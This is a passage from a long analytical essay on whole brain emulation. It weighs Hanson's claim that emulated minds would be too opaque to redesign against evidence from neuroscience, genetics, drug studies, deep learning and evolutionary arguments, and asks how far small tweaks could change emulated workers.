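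A machine with very few parts can also be hard to explain. Byrnes gives an example in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*. In 1996 Adrian Thompson used a process of variation and selection to design a circuit on a programmable chip. The circuit had 37 logic gates and did a job that seemed impossible with so few. It behaved differently on supposedly identical chips, it didn't use all its transistors as on/off switches, and some of its parts seemed to influence each other through stray electromagnetic effects. Thompson did not try to explain it in his paper. Byrnes thinks a good physicist could work out roughly what mattered most, but that for some details there may be no better explanation than running a simulation.

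### Old financial software

In 2016 Hanson asked Rafal Smigrodzki to imagine being given dozens of decades-old financial programs that all do similar jobs, and having to work out from them a generic financial system that could do the same jobs. The programs are available only as object code, the machine instructions that a computer runs, without the readable source code they came from. Hanson thinks anyone designing a generic mind would face the same difficulty, because human brains are the only examples and they are like object code with no source code available.

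Smigrodzki's main objection was that programmers wrote the old financial software line by line, whereas brains organize themselves by applying basic principles to the data that reach them. The resulting structures, such as memories, are orders of magnitude larger than the principles. Someone who knew those few principles could build a generic mind and let it develop these structures from data.

Hanson replied that learning software, usually based on statistics, has existed for decades, and that a pile of old statistical programs in object code would be just as hard to decipher. Object code can also be far larger than its source for reasons unrelated to learning. He said Smigrodzki didn't know whether the brain embodies only a few principles or also needs "masses of other implementation details" to work.

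The statistical programs are a good test, but they support Hanson's argument less than he supposed. The difficulty of finding a method in object code depends a great deal on what the searcher already knows. The method for fitting a straight line to data takes a few lines of algebra, which in object code would be among thousands of instructions for reading files and printing tables. A person who didn't know the method might search for years, while a statistician who suspected what the program did could look for the relevant sums and find them.

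Smigrodzki also argued that old software comes with a programmer's scattered comments at best, while whole scientific disciplines describe the brain and will have advanced enormously by the time anyone can emulate one. Hanson's reply did not address this.

Smigrodzki also observed that software comes in many languages and structures, while emulations would differ only slightly from one another. Hanson answered that nobody knows whether the different parts of a brain are all in the same "language". Both could be right, since people's brains may closely resemble each other even if each contains many different kinds of parts.

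Smigrodzki cited brain-machine interfaces as evidence that the brain is modular. With a few hundred electrodes and some signal-processing software, engineers can bypass the cerebellum, some deeper structures and the spinal cord, and still let a person move a limb. He argued that if such crude equipment can replace whole sections of the nervous system, people with access to every cell of an emulation could isolate and keep its most important memories and attitudes, and discard the accumulated clutter. Hanson said that one case did not show that brains are more modular than most software, and that the rest of the argument sounded like "wishful thinking".

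The interface does show that engineers can intervene in the system near its output, where signals are turning into commands for muscles. They know what the output should be, and the patient can practice until it is correct. Someone trying to separate a person's memories of a marriage from everything else she learned during those years has neither advantage.

### How much design fits in a genome

The best argument that the brain has a short description starts from DNA. In a 2011 debate reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that the human genome comes to about 750 megabytes. (It has some three billion letters, each with four possible values, which take two bits to store.) He took at least 90 percent of it to be junk. The rest has to describe the whole body, so he concluded that the brain's design is not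 very complicated compared with Windows Vista, then a recent Microsoft operating system.

The adult brain holds far more than that. Recording one bit for each of its roughly 85 trillion connections would take more than ten terabytes, about 14,000 times the size of the genome. Since the genome is too small to list these connections, it must contain rules by which brains grow and learn. Those rules, together with experience, produce the rest, so Smigrodzki was right at least about the proportions.

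The argument limits how complex the innate design can be, but the limit is high. A tenth of 750 megabytes is 75 megabytes, or nearly two million lines of ordinary source code. Byrnes's limit on the number of functional components in the brain, based on our roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes, is also loose. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, he puts it at "hundreds to low thousands". At the low end, a generation of scientists might explain most of them. Even a few thousand would be manageable if different groups could work in parallel, but the work would be much slower if nobody could explain one component without first explaining forty others.

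In his essay on brain code, Hanson gives a reason to expect the slower case. A programmer who needs something new can start typing on a blank screen, so software ends up modular but poorly organized. Evolution could not add new code so freely, because brain tissue takes up space and burns energy. It had to add tissue, delete something old, or find a more compact way to do what the brain already did. Hanson thinks that over eons this pressure made brain code better organized and more abstract than artificial code, but also less modular.

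On this account the innate design would be both short and tangled, like a compressed file, which is much smaller than the original but can be ruined by changing one byte. Neither man's view would fully fit. The design would rest on a few principles, as Smigrodzki holds, but without his separate modules, and it would be tangled, as Hanson holds, but less bulky than he supposes.

### Architecture and content

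Yudkowsky guessed that people needed about ten more insights to understand intelligence, and certainly not a thousand. He admitted that he got this number by reading surveys of the field and judging how much was missing. He also argued from chimpanzees. They have almost the same brain areas as humans, and the two lines separated only about five million years ago, too recently for evolution to have added much complex machinery. Yet a chimpanzee raised by people doesn't become a scientist, so a small difference in architecture apparently has a very large effect on ability.

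Hanson attributed the difference mostly to culture. Once humans could pass on what they learned, they accumulated knowledge that no single brain could have worked out. In his view, a mind is powerful mainly because of the many things it knows and the many routines it can use. He compared it to New York, whose streets and pipes are badly laid out. A better-planned city built in the desert would attract few residents, because New York's value comes from its people and the specific things they do.

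He gave more of his reasons five years later in a conversation with the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which published its notes as *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* (2016). He thinks the brain consists of many modules with different structures, and that one mental task may use many of them. The more modules there are, the less the whole gains from improving any one. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes the corresponding passage of the book, where Hanson compares brains to ecosystems and cities, in which architecture matters less than "a mass of capable detail". People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and Hanson suggests in the same passage that this is because each test uses many of the same modules.

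The effects of brain damage are good evidence that parts of the brain are specialized. *Neuroscience basics for LessWrongians*, an essay prompted by the 2011 debate, retells Oliver Sacks's case of a man who could describe a glove as a continuous surface with "five outpouchings" but could not say what it was. Damage to the same area tends to cause similar losses in different people, so the brain's layout must be partly innate.

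The essay also discusses a 2005 experiment by Quiroga and colleagues, who recorded from electrodes in the brains of epilepsy patients. One neuron responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name, but not to the other people and things they tried. The genome could not specify a response to Halle Berry, so the patient must have learned it. But such cells are not found throughout the brain, and the essay argues from this that the region where they occur has its own wiring for learning to recognize particular people and objects. If that is true of many regions, the brain might have dozens of specialized learning systems. That would be more than Smigrodzki's few principles, but far fewer than one mechanism for each thing a person knows.

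### The genetics of intelligence

Studies of how people differ seem at first to support Hanson. In a genome-wide association study, researchers compare many people's DNA at millions of points to find variants associated with higher or lower scores. Savage, Jansen and colleagues (*Nature Genetics*, 2018) combined data on 269,867 people and found 205 regions of the genome associated with intelligence, which they linked to 1,016 genes. A score that added up the effects of variants across the genome predicted only about 5 percent of the variation in test results. Individual effects are tiny. When Lee and colleagues (2018) studied the schooling of about 1.1 million people, the typical variant they detected was associated with less than two extra weeks in school.

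So a great many genes affect how well a brain performs. But these studies detect only what varies between people, and Yudkowsky argued in the debate that the most complex machinery should not vary. If a mechanism needed ten genes and each were present in half the population, only (1/2)^10 of people, or about one in a thousand, would have all ten, and evolution could hardly favor a mechanism that rare. Complex machinery therefore has to evolve piece by piece, with each piece becoming nearly universal before the next one depends on it. As a result, almost everyone has the same machinery, and studies of differences between people can't detect it.

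The genetic variants linked to intelligence are like the many small faults that can slow a car, such as a soft tire or a worn spark plug. A survey of thousands of cars would find many such faults without revealing whether the engine works on one principle or fifty. The genetic findings are good evidence that intelligence depends on many parts, but they provide very little evidence about whether its workings can be described briefly.

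### A microprocessor studied as if it were a brain

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether the usual methods of neuroscience would recover a short description where one exists. They applied the methods to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. Engineers understand this chip completely. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out on numbers held in a few registers, and goes on to the next. Other researchers had photographed the chip through a microscope and traced the connections of its 3,510 transistors. A simulator using this wiring and a rule for how each transistor behaves could run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, which Jonas and Kording treated as the chip's three behaviors.

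The experimenters could record every transistor and disable any of them. When they removed transistors one at a time, 1,565 of the removals made no difference, 1,560 stopped all three games from starting, and the remaining 385 stopped one or two. The transistors in this last group do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, which one game happened to need at that point and another did not. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that a transistor was specific to Donkey Kong because removing it stopped only that game.

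Other methods misled them in a similar way. Some transistors switched on at rates that closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel, though they had no direct role in setting it. The chip's activity, averaged over a region, showed rhythms much like those in brain recordings, but these were a by-product of the computation. A statistical test for influence between regions correctly identified some connections and missed others. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some matched the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. They could recognize these only because they already had a list of 25 known signals for comparison.

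The chip should have been much easier to understand than a brain. It has one type of transistor, while a human brain has hundreds of types of neuron, and its modules are fewer and clearer. The experiment shows that complete data and unlimited access are not enough to produce understanding. It also closely matches the situation Hanson predicts for emulations, because the researchers could run the games on the simulator but could not use their methods to work out how it ran them.

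But the chip does have a short description, which undergraduates learn. The methods' failure therefore didn't show that the chip was hard to describe, and decades of modest progress with similar methods don't show that the brain is. Jonas and Kording add that they studied the chip only while games were starting up, and that simpler programs written to exercise one operation at a time might have revealed much more. Neuroscientists can rarely isolate a single operation in a living brain, but the owner of an emulation might be able to do so by feeding any input to one small region and resetting it between trials.

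### Different settings, same rhythm

Eve Marder's group has studied the lobster stomach circuit that Byrnes cited for decades. The circuit is part of a cluster of neurons that crabs also have. According to *Functional connectivity in a rhythmic inhibitory circuit using Granger causality*, the cluster has 26 neurons in a crab, and about a third of them form the core of the circuit for one rhythm. Three electrically coupled cells act as a pacemaker and fire together in bursts. Each burst inhibits the other cells, which fire in turn as they recover, and then the pacemaker fires again.

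Those three sentences explain the rhythm fairly well, but it is harder to say which strengths of current and synapse produce it. The model in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* reduces the circuit to three cells and seven chemical synapses, but each cell still has nine kinds of electrical current, and every current and synapse has a strength. In 2004 Prinz, Bucher and Marder ran more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model with different combinations of strengths, and found that widely different combinations produced almost indistinguishable rhythms. In a 2026 study, *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, a set of simpler model circuits all fired in the same order, yet seven of their 15 parameters ranged over more than 94 percent of the allowed values.

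Most of these settings thus have no single correct value. A full account of one animal's circuit would be long, and much of it would be wrong for the next animal. This variation is a problem for building an emulation from average measurements, because an emulation depends on how the values in one individual fit together. It matters much less for understanding what the circuit does. Byrnes remarks that a programmer who needs a rhythm can write one in a single line of Python, however the lobster produces its own. He argues that if a circuit does something useful, people can find out what that is and write their own code for it, even if the biological mechanism remains a mess.

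Byrnes is most confident of this for the neocortex, the large folded outer layer of the brain. He regards it as a fairly uniform machine that learns patterns, predicts what will happen, and picks actions that bring reward. He expects less simplicity in the brainstem and hypothalamus, where he places the instincts. An instinct might have helped our ancestors in 500 situations and harmed them in another 499, and it would then have no simple explanation. He admits that his view of the cortex is uncommon and that many neuroscientists expect understanding the brain to take centuries. He suspects that by "understanding" they mean explaining how cells carry out every calculation.

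In *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?*, Hanson comes close to agreeing about how the brain divides into simple and complex parts. He allows that simple models might be enough for large parts of the brain by volume, but adds that the other parts could still "contain vast complexity". Even if a simple system could do each human task, he argues, doing all of them might take a complex one. They disagree about whether the general learner in the cortex does most of the tasks that matter.

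### The rule and what it produces

Deep learning, the method behind current AI systems, gives some evidence on that question. A programmer sets up a network of simple units joined by adjustable connection strengths, or weights, which start out random. The computer runs the network on an example, measures the error L in its answer, and shifts each weight w slightly in the direction that makes the error smaller:

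w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. The computer repeats this over very many examples. The same rule updates every weight, and it contains nothing about dogs or grammar.

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code, which students can learn to understand in an ordinary course, can define a network that learns to recognize objects. After training, anyone can inspect every weight and every step of the computation, but nobody has a similarly compact account of how the network tells a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording conjecture that the brain's rules of development and learning are also far easier to understand than the connections they produce. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) similarly observed that even when an artificial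 network's wiring, learning rule and entire training history are known, it is unclear what would count as understanding it.

Some trained networks are simpler than they look. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "grokking", in which a network seems only to memorize its examples for a long time, then abruptly starts to handle new ones correctly. Measures of its internal complexity usually fall at the same time, which suggests that a compact method has replaced many stored answers. Parts of what a brain has learned may be similarly compact, though researchers would still have to find them.

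Deep learning also bears on the old argument about content. Hanson's example in 2011 was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that could modify itself but soon stopped improving. Lenat concluded that it had too little knowledge and began a successor, Cyc, whose builders supplied knowledge directly. Language models have since acquired far more knowledge than Cyc through a short, general training rule applied to enormous amounts of text. Hanson was right that a capable mind needs a vast amount of content, but he expected people to accumulate it piece by piece, and most of it was instead learned automatically. In the 2016 conversation, Open Philanthropy had already suggested that a very complicated AI might get its complexity from a small set of learning algorithms.

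The success of artificial networks shows that a general ability to learn doesn't require thousands of separately designed mechanisms, which removes one of the main reasons for thinking that the brain must have them. The brain's rules still may not be short, because engineers chose theirs partly for simplicity, and natural selection doesn't favor rules for being simple.

Premise 2 is therefore much stronger for what a mind has learned than for how it learns. If people discovered the brain's learning rules, they could grow a new mind from them, which was Smigrodzki's first proposal. His second proposal, to keep an emulation's most important memories and discard the clutter, requires finding particular things in what the mind has learned, and the learning rules don't indicate where those are.

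The same difficulty applies to the aging emulations in Hanson's book. In his essay on brain code, he says that people lose flexibility because the code they learn over a lifetime "rots", as software does after too many revisions, while the older, evolved systems they learn with show little sign of rot. If so, an emulation that has grown rigid after three subjective centuries still has a sound learning system. Engineers who understood that system perfectly could restart it empty, but they could not repair the rot, because it is in learned content that they still could not read.

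## What small changes to an emulated mind could do

Engineers could make an emulated lawyer calmer, more alert or less interested in sex even if they could not find her knowledge of contracts in the emulation. Psychiatric drugs already change people in these ways. They alter chemical signals, and the rest of the brain responds in ways nobody fully understands. Hanson's third premise allows for such changes, and he expects emulations to use many of them. Whether emulations would stay recognizably human therefore depends on how much these small changes could do.

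### What software adds to a drug

A swallowed drug travels in the blood to every organ. Methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, slows the removal of two signaling chemicals, dopamine and noradrenaline, from the gaps between neurons throughout the brain, and it also speeds up the heart. In an emulation, the rate of removal would be a number in the cell models, so an engineer could halve it in only one part of the frontal cortex. In the notation used earlier, the engineer would replace f and g with slightly different rules for a chosen set of units and leave the rest of the scan unchanged.

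In his Slate Star Codex review of *The Age of Em*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander describes the advantages of simulating a stimulant's effects in an emulation over giving a person the drug. Emulations have no bodies to harm, so doses could be higher. Many of a stimulant's unwanted mental effects come from parts of the brain that aren't involved in its benefits, and software could leave those parts alone. An employer could also switch the change on and off, and reload a worker from a backup if something went wrong. Alexander compares the engineers making such changes to someone who doesn't know HTML but can usually work out how to change a web page's background color.

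Switching a tweak off doesn't undo all its effects. If the lawyer spends a month with her confidence turned up, she will still remember that month after the engineers turn it down again, and she may keep the habits she formed. Restoring a copy from before the change would remove those memories and habits, but she would also lose everything else she learned that month.

Brain cells also adapt to many drugs, for example by making fewer of the receptors the drug acts on. A faithful emulation would adapt in the same way, so the effects of some tweaks would fade over subjective weeks. Engineers could try to block the adaptation, but that would have effects of its own. Cell models tested only under ordinary conditions might also fail under altered ones. A model that left out gene activity, as Byrnes fears some would, might respond to a simulated drug in ways no living brain does.

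Engineers would have to choose an emulation's hormone levels even if they didn't want to change the person. For example, most of the testosterone that acts on a man's brain comes from elsewhere in his body, so somebody would have to decide how much his emulation gets. Hanson thinks some emulations would want very little sexual desire, because sex takes time and attention and they don't need it to reproduce. In a passage that Alexander quotes, Hanson suggests tweaks with effects like those of castration, perhaps with an on-off switch that the emulation controls. He still expects demand for sex and lasting couples to persist.

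### Workers who want only to work

Alexander thinks Hanson greatly underestimates what such changes would do. He points out that a high enough dose of the antidepressant Paxil can already suppress sexual desire in people who aren't emulations. He expects emulations to adopt this change almost at once, and he raises two other tweaks that worry him more.

One small change would be a stimulant confined to the brain areas where it helps. Employers would have every reason to give it to all their workers all the time. Alexander mentions a song by Zack Davis about an emulated contract drafter whose mind wanders to philosophy. In Alexander's scenario, the employer could stop the wandering by raising the dose, instead of deleting the worker and starting again.

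The other is "wireheading", or stimulating the brain's reward system directly. Emulations that controlled their own reward systems would no longer have any use for leisure. If their bosses controlled those systems instead, Alexander argues, the workers would be in a worse position than slaves. Wireheading combined with the stimulant could produce workers who never think, or want to think, about anything except their current task. He sees almost no interesting difference between a world of such workers and an economy run entirely by algorithms.

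All of these changes are tweaks, because none of them reorganizes a mind. If Alexander is right, people could turn an emulation into something few would recognize as a person, even while knowing far too little to redesign it.

Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em* that removing these things from workers would often make them less productive. Workers who take breaks get more done, and this seems to have little to do with motivation. Mind-wandering distracts from the immediate task but may reveal a hidden problem or an opportunity. Workers who attend only to their tasks often lose out to colleagues who build relationships, and love and sex help people form and keep relationships. Alexander himself had a demanding job and wrote long essays in his spare time, and Hanson thought he probably wouldn't have done much more on drugs that made him forget sex and daydream less. Because these traits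 helped our ancestors compete, Hanson expects people to repair and repurpose them before discarding them, though he offered no assurances about the long term.

This reply is about whether such workers would be profitable, so people might still be able to make them if they wanted to. It is also weaker for copies made for a short task, which Hanson calls "spurs" and thinks would do most of the work. He expects many of these tasks to take about a subjective hour. A spur that will end within the hour doesn't need to build goodwill with colleagues and could probably do without a break. Its employer could apply the stimulant only to the copies and leave the original alone, with her marriage and her daydreams. The original would then remain much as Hanson describes her, while her copies would spend most of their working hours more like the workers Alexander describes.

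Emulated workers might be unusually compliant even without tweaks. The economist Bryan Caplan asked on Econlib in June 2016 why employers wouldn't mostly copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. Caplan thinks such careful selection undermines Hanson's habit of predicting emulations' behavior from how people usually behave. Hanson does expect selection to favor people who work perhaps 12 hours a day. But he also expects successful emulations to be married and religious more often than people are now, because he thinks such people are more productive. Such selection can't produce anyone outside the human range, though it could make one end of that range very common.

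Caplan also doubts that employers would need to keep emulations content. Hanson argued that pain must be a poor motivator for skilled work because modern employers rarely use it. Caplan replied that free workers would quit if employers used it, whereas Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, and the fear of execution motivated them powerfully. His example suggests that people can do difficult, inventive work under crude control of their motives, which makes it harder for Hanson to argue that such control would be unprofitable.

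A reader of Caplan's post proposed a larger change: removing self-awareness but keeping the intellect, so that nobody would have to motivate emulations or fear them. Hanson replied that nobody knows of a part of the brain that is responsible for self-awareness and could be removed while "the rest [keeps] working fine". A drug can lower sexual desire because desire depends partly on a few chemical signals that act widely. Nobody has found a comparable signal that turns off self-awareness while leaving the intellect intact.

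### How much drugs and stimulation do now

Drugs that alter a single chemical signal can change what people want, sometimes drastically. *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease* (Weintraub et al., 2010) reports on 3,090 patients, many of whom took drugs that imitate dopamine in order to move more easily. About 17 percent of the patients on these drugs had a disorder such as compulsive gambling, shopping or sexual behavior, compared with about 7 percent of the others. The study compared patients at a single time, so the drugs may not explain the whole difference, but such habits often fade when doctors reduce the dose.

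The effects on ability are much smaller. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) combined placebo-controlled studies of people who were not short of sleep. Modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, improved performance on mental tests by 0.12 standard deviations on average, enough to move someone from the middle of a group to about the 55th percentile. Methylphenidate improved it by 0.21, enough to reach about the 58th. Its effects on recall and sustained attention were roughly twice its average effect. Amphetamine had no reliable effect.

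Doing better on a test of attention may not help with a harder problem. Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, gave 40 people methylphenidate, modafinil, dextroamphetamine or a placebo on different occasions and asked them to solve "knapsack" problems, which involve choosing from items of different weights and values to get the highest total value without going over a weight limit. On the drugs, people spent longer and tried more combinations, but they worked less systematically and the value they reached fell slightly. Participants who did better than average on the placebo tended to do worse than average on a drug.

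If stimulants mainly help people with poor attention, they may do nothing for emulated workers or make them perform worse, since employers would mostly copy exceptionally productive people.

Electrical stimulation through the scalp has a mixed record. *Quantitative review finds no evidence of cognitive effects in healthy populations from single-session transcranial direct current stimulation* (Horvath, Forte and Carter, 2015) pooled studies of weak steady currents and found no reliable benefit on any of the mental tasks it could compare. *Long-lasting, dissociable improvements in working memory and long-term memory in older adults with repetitive neuromodulation* (Grover and colleagues, 2022) reports better results with currents that alternate at chosen rhythms. After four daily 20-minute sessions, people aged 65 to 88 remembered lists of words better, and the gain lasted at least a month.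 Their memories may have had more room to improve than those of a worker at her peak.

The pattern is similar for single genes. *Common genetic variants associated with cognitive performance identified using the proxy-phenotype method* (Rietveld et al., 2014) reports variants for which each copy was associated with a difference of about 0.3 IQ points. A few rare mutations severely lower intelligence, but nobody has found a common variant that raises it by nearly as much.

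All of these tools are blunt, and a tweak confined to the right cells could do better than a pill. But the gain from at least one kind of tweak seems limited, judging by Hanson's figures. He writes that mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1 percent a minute and that rest restores it at about 1 percent a minute. At those rates, a person who works for an hour averages about 97 percent of her best and then needs six minutes to recover, so a tweak that abolished fatigue would raise her output by about 13 percent. Copying might achieve much the same without a tweak. In Alexander's example, a hospital saves a surgeon after a good night's sleep, runs her until she tires, and then starts again from the saved copy.

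### Why easy gains in ability should be rare

Evolution gives us a general reason to expect small changes to have only small effects on ability. If changing one chemical signal made people much cleverer with no drawbacks, some of our ancestors would probably have been born with a mutation that did the same thing. They would have left more descendants, and by now everyone would have the mutation.

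In *Algernon's Law*, Yudkowsky (1996) named this argument after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*. The law is that "any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." He meant it as a guide for people who want to improve brains, like the engineer's assumption that whatever can go wrong will. He thought they could get around it, but never by accident.

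Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, turned the argument into a test, the evolutionary optimality challenge, in which anyone who proposes an enhancement should explain why we have not already evolved it. They accept three kinds of answer. Conditions may have changed since our ancestors' time, so a compromise that suited them no longer suits us. What we want may differ from what helped our ancestors reproduce. Or natural selection may have been unable to produce the trait, for instance because it needs materials that no organism can make. Gwern (2010), in *The Algernon Argument*, used the same reasoning to explain why most supplements sold to sharpen the mind fail. An enhancement can be an exception if it is complicated, if it is minor, or if it reduces reproduction in a way its user doesn't mind.

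Some of the constraints on our ancestors' brains would not apply to an emulation. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), which updates the test, starts with energy. The brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's mass but uses about 20 percent of its energy, or about 60 percent in a newborn. Mental effort lowers blood sugar by about 5 percent, and raising blood sugar improves performance on demanding tasks. An emulation has no real blood and cannot starve, so if its cell models respond to sugar, engineers could keep the level wherever the emulation works best. A larger brain would still cost more to run because it would need more hardware, but an employer could pay for that whenever the extra output was worth more.

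Birth also limits brain size, because a baby's head has to fit through the mother's pelvis. Brain size correlates with mental ability at about 0.4, so Bostrom and colleagues think that slightly more brain growth before birth or in infancy might be an enhancement, now that surgeons can deliver babies by cesarean section. An emulation doesn't have to be born, but a scan of an adult would copy a brain that had already grown under this limit. Adding tissue to it would be a redesign, and Hanson doubts that early builders could grow a new brain from the start.

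Changed conditions also allow trades between abilities. Our ancestors had to watch for predators, and few needed to concentrate on a page of figures for hours. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that methylphenidate and amphetamine help people concentrate but reduce their broader awareness of their surroundings. They also imagine giving more of the cortex to mathematics and less to smell or navigation. Such trades suit emulations especially well, since a spur drafting one contract in a virtual office would not need to smell smoke. Of these changes, the shift in attention is the only one a tweak could make, because reassigning cortex would reorganize the mind.

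Yudkowsky had proposed a similar method, which he called specialization. He hoped that stimulating an emotion in childhood would direct more neurons to the abilities that the emotion calls on. He expected other abilities to suffer and thought there was basically no way to predict which. The method depends on a brain that is still developing, so it would not work on a scanned adult.

Other improvements may require several changes at once, each harmful alone. Natural selection can rarely produce these improvements because it has to build piece by piece. Both Yudkowsky and Bostrom's group see an opportunity for engineers, who can plan all the changes in advance. But engineers would need to know how the changes would interact, and Hanson assumes people won't know that.

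The exception for differing goals is much wider. Contraception passes the test easily, since natural selection would never favor a convenient way to avoid having children. What employers want also differs from what natural selection favors. In asking why people have limited mental energy, Yudkowsky suggested that we get bored when we work hard at something with no benefit that evolution could have selected for. Among our ancestors, anyone who could happily sort papers for years while ignoring food and rivals would have left few children, but an employer might want such a worker. The evolutionary argument is therefore a reason to doubt that tweaks could make emulations much cleverer, but hardly a reason to doubt that tweaks could change what they want. The drug studies show the same difference between changing ability and changing motivation.

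### What a thousand tweaks would add up to

The argument so far is about single changes, but Hanson, in his reasoning about wages, assumes that employers will have 1,000 useful tweaks to choose from. If each tweak multiplies an emulation's output by 1 + g, and an employer can combine n of them without interference, together they multiply output by (1 + g)^n.

| Independent tweaks applied together | Output if each adds 0.1% | Output if each adds 1% |
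|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.01 times | 1.10 times |
| 100 | 1.11 times | 2.7 times |
| 1,000 | 2.7 times | about 21,000 times |

A worker who produces 2.7 times as much as before could still be an ordinary, very capable person, but no ordinary person could produce 21,000 times as much. Seventy independent tweaks that each raise output by 1 percent would be enough to double it. Each tweak in the right-hand column would have too small an effect to detect in a drug trial of normal size.

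The evolutionary argument doesn't exclude such tweaks, since Yudkowsky's law covers only major enhancements. Small advantages spread slowly. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a recessive mutation that raises fitness by 0.1 percent, which would need 9,200 generations to spread from one in ten thousand to half the population. At 25 years a generation, that is 230,000 years, during which the conditions that made the mutation useful could easily change. Many minor improvements could therefore still be missing from human brains.

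Employers would want even minor improvements. A commenter on Hanson's reply to Alexander pointed out that an emulation able to do the same work with 10 percent less computing could be copied until it took over an industry, and that its designers could charge a share of the wages. On Overcoming Bias, another reader replied to a similar suggestion by saying that the time and money might earn more elsewhere. If so, tweaks would accumulate more slowly, but that wouldn't limit how much they could eventually change a mind.

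Hanson's conclusion therefore holds only if the tweaks are very small or overlap. Tweaks overlap when they do the same job by different means. Two changes that both improve concentration, for example, may add little more than the better one alone, because someone already concentrating fully has nothing left to gain. If 1,000 tweaks of 1 percent each worked through only 20 mechanisms, and only the best tweak for each mechanism counted, together they would raise output by 22 percent. McCluskey reports that Hanson expects tweaks at most to double IQ before returns diminish, which suggests that Hanson has this kind of overlap in mind.

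The drug trials give this some support. Modafinil, methylphenidate and amphetamine all act partly through dopamine, and the above-average problem solvers who did worse on them may already have been near their best level. Three such drugs taken together can't be expected to give three times the benefit.

Genetics provides the best evidence on the other side. Scores like the one Savage, Jansen and colleagues used are sums of small effects, and they work reasonably well within the ordinary human range. If 1,000 variants each added 0.3 IQ points per copy, and the average person carried one of two possible favorable copies of each, supplying the missing copies would raise IQ by 300 points, provided the effects kept adding up. No one has tested a sum so far outside the human range, and it probably fails well before then. Even a tenth of that gain, though, would make an average person exceptional.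 But many of these variants probably act while the brain is growing, and an engineer working from an adult scan would have no simple setting that reproduced their effects.

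## Whether trial and selection could replace understanding

Natural selection produced the human brain without anyone understanding it, so people might be able to improve an emulation the same way. They would make many copies, alter each one at random, test them all on difficult problems, and repeat the process with copies of the best performers. This kind of search, called an evolutionary algorithm, requires a way to score a mind but no knowledge of how the mind works. If it succeeded, emulations could become far more intelligent than any human while remaining completely opaque, and Hanson would be wrong that trial and error cannot make up for missing knowledge.

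Hanson argues that brains are too fragile to improve by trial and selection, since almost any random change would make one worse. He has reportedly not been fully confident about this, but he doubted that such enhancement would change the emulations' society dramatically even if it worked.

How well trial and selection could work depends heavily on what experimenters alter. Changing individual synapses at random would mostly scramble what one person has learned. Natural selection varied the rules by which a brain grows, but a scanned adult's brain has already grown. The closest experimenters could come is to alter the cell models at random. Most such changes are tweaks, so the search would be like looking for new drugs without a theory of how drugs work.

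### What surviving brain damage shows

Critics of Hanson's answer point out that people can lose much of their brain and still function. In *Intrinsic Functional Connectivity of the Brain*, Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) studied six adults who had undergone surgery for severe epilepsy between the ages of three months and eleven years. Surgeons had removed or disconnected one hemisphere of each patient's brain. The six scored from 91 to 118 on a test of verbal comprehension with a population average of 100. Brain scans showed that regions which normally work together did so about as strongly in the remaining hemisphere as in other people. The main difference was that separate networks were more closely coupled than usual.

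Adults can sometimes recover too. In *Case Report*, Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2022) describe a middle-aged man who was functioning well six years after a massive stroke destroyed nearly all of one hemisphere of his brain.

These cases rule out the strongest version of Hanson's answer, in which a brain stops working if anything is out of place, but they also show losses. The same six adults scored between 72 and 95 on a test of perceptual organization, with an average of about 85, although the researchers had chosen them because they functioned well. Bisten, Grün and colleagues tested a broader group of 22 people after similar surgery (*Structural White Matter Correlates of the Crowding Effect*, 2025). In some of them, the remaining hemisphere had kept language at the expense of other abilities, which neuropsychologists call crowding. This subgroup had a median verbal IQ of 85.5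 and a median nonverbal IQ of 64.5, compared with 71.5 and 73.5 for the others. The team had excluded nine people who could not complete the brain scans, so the usual outcome may be worse.

Nothing in these studies suggests that losing half a brain makes anyone more capable than a healthy person. Surgery helped the epilepsy patients because it stopped their seizures, and the rest of the brain then had years to take over lost functions. An experimenter who altered an emulation and tested it the same day would see it before any such recovery. A system can also tolerate a change without gaining from it. Jonas and Kording could remove any one of nearly half the transistors in their game chip without stopping any of the three games, but doing so didn't improve the chip.

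Robustness would still help a search in one way. If most small alterations left an emulation working, experimenters could let harmless ones accumulate until some combination proved useful.

Brains may also be robust to some kinds of change and sensitive to others. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, contrasts the brain's moment-to-moment signal processing with changes in its synapses over hours and days. Signal processing seems robust, since patients who lose a lot of brain tissue can still think and speak. Synaptic change seems to depend on fine molecular details. Benzodiazepines impair memory formation, and a difference of one amino acid in the enzyme COMT measurably affects how people think. The essay suggests that an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules would probably remain coherent but gradually become a different person,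 as someone might after years on a drug. An alteration of this kind could pass short tests and cause harm later.

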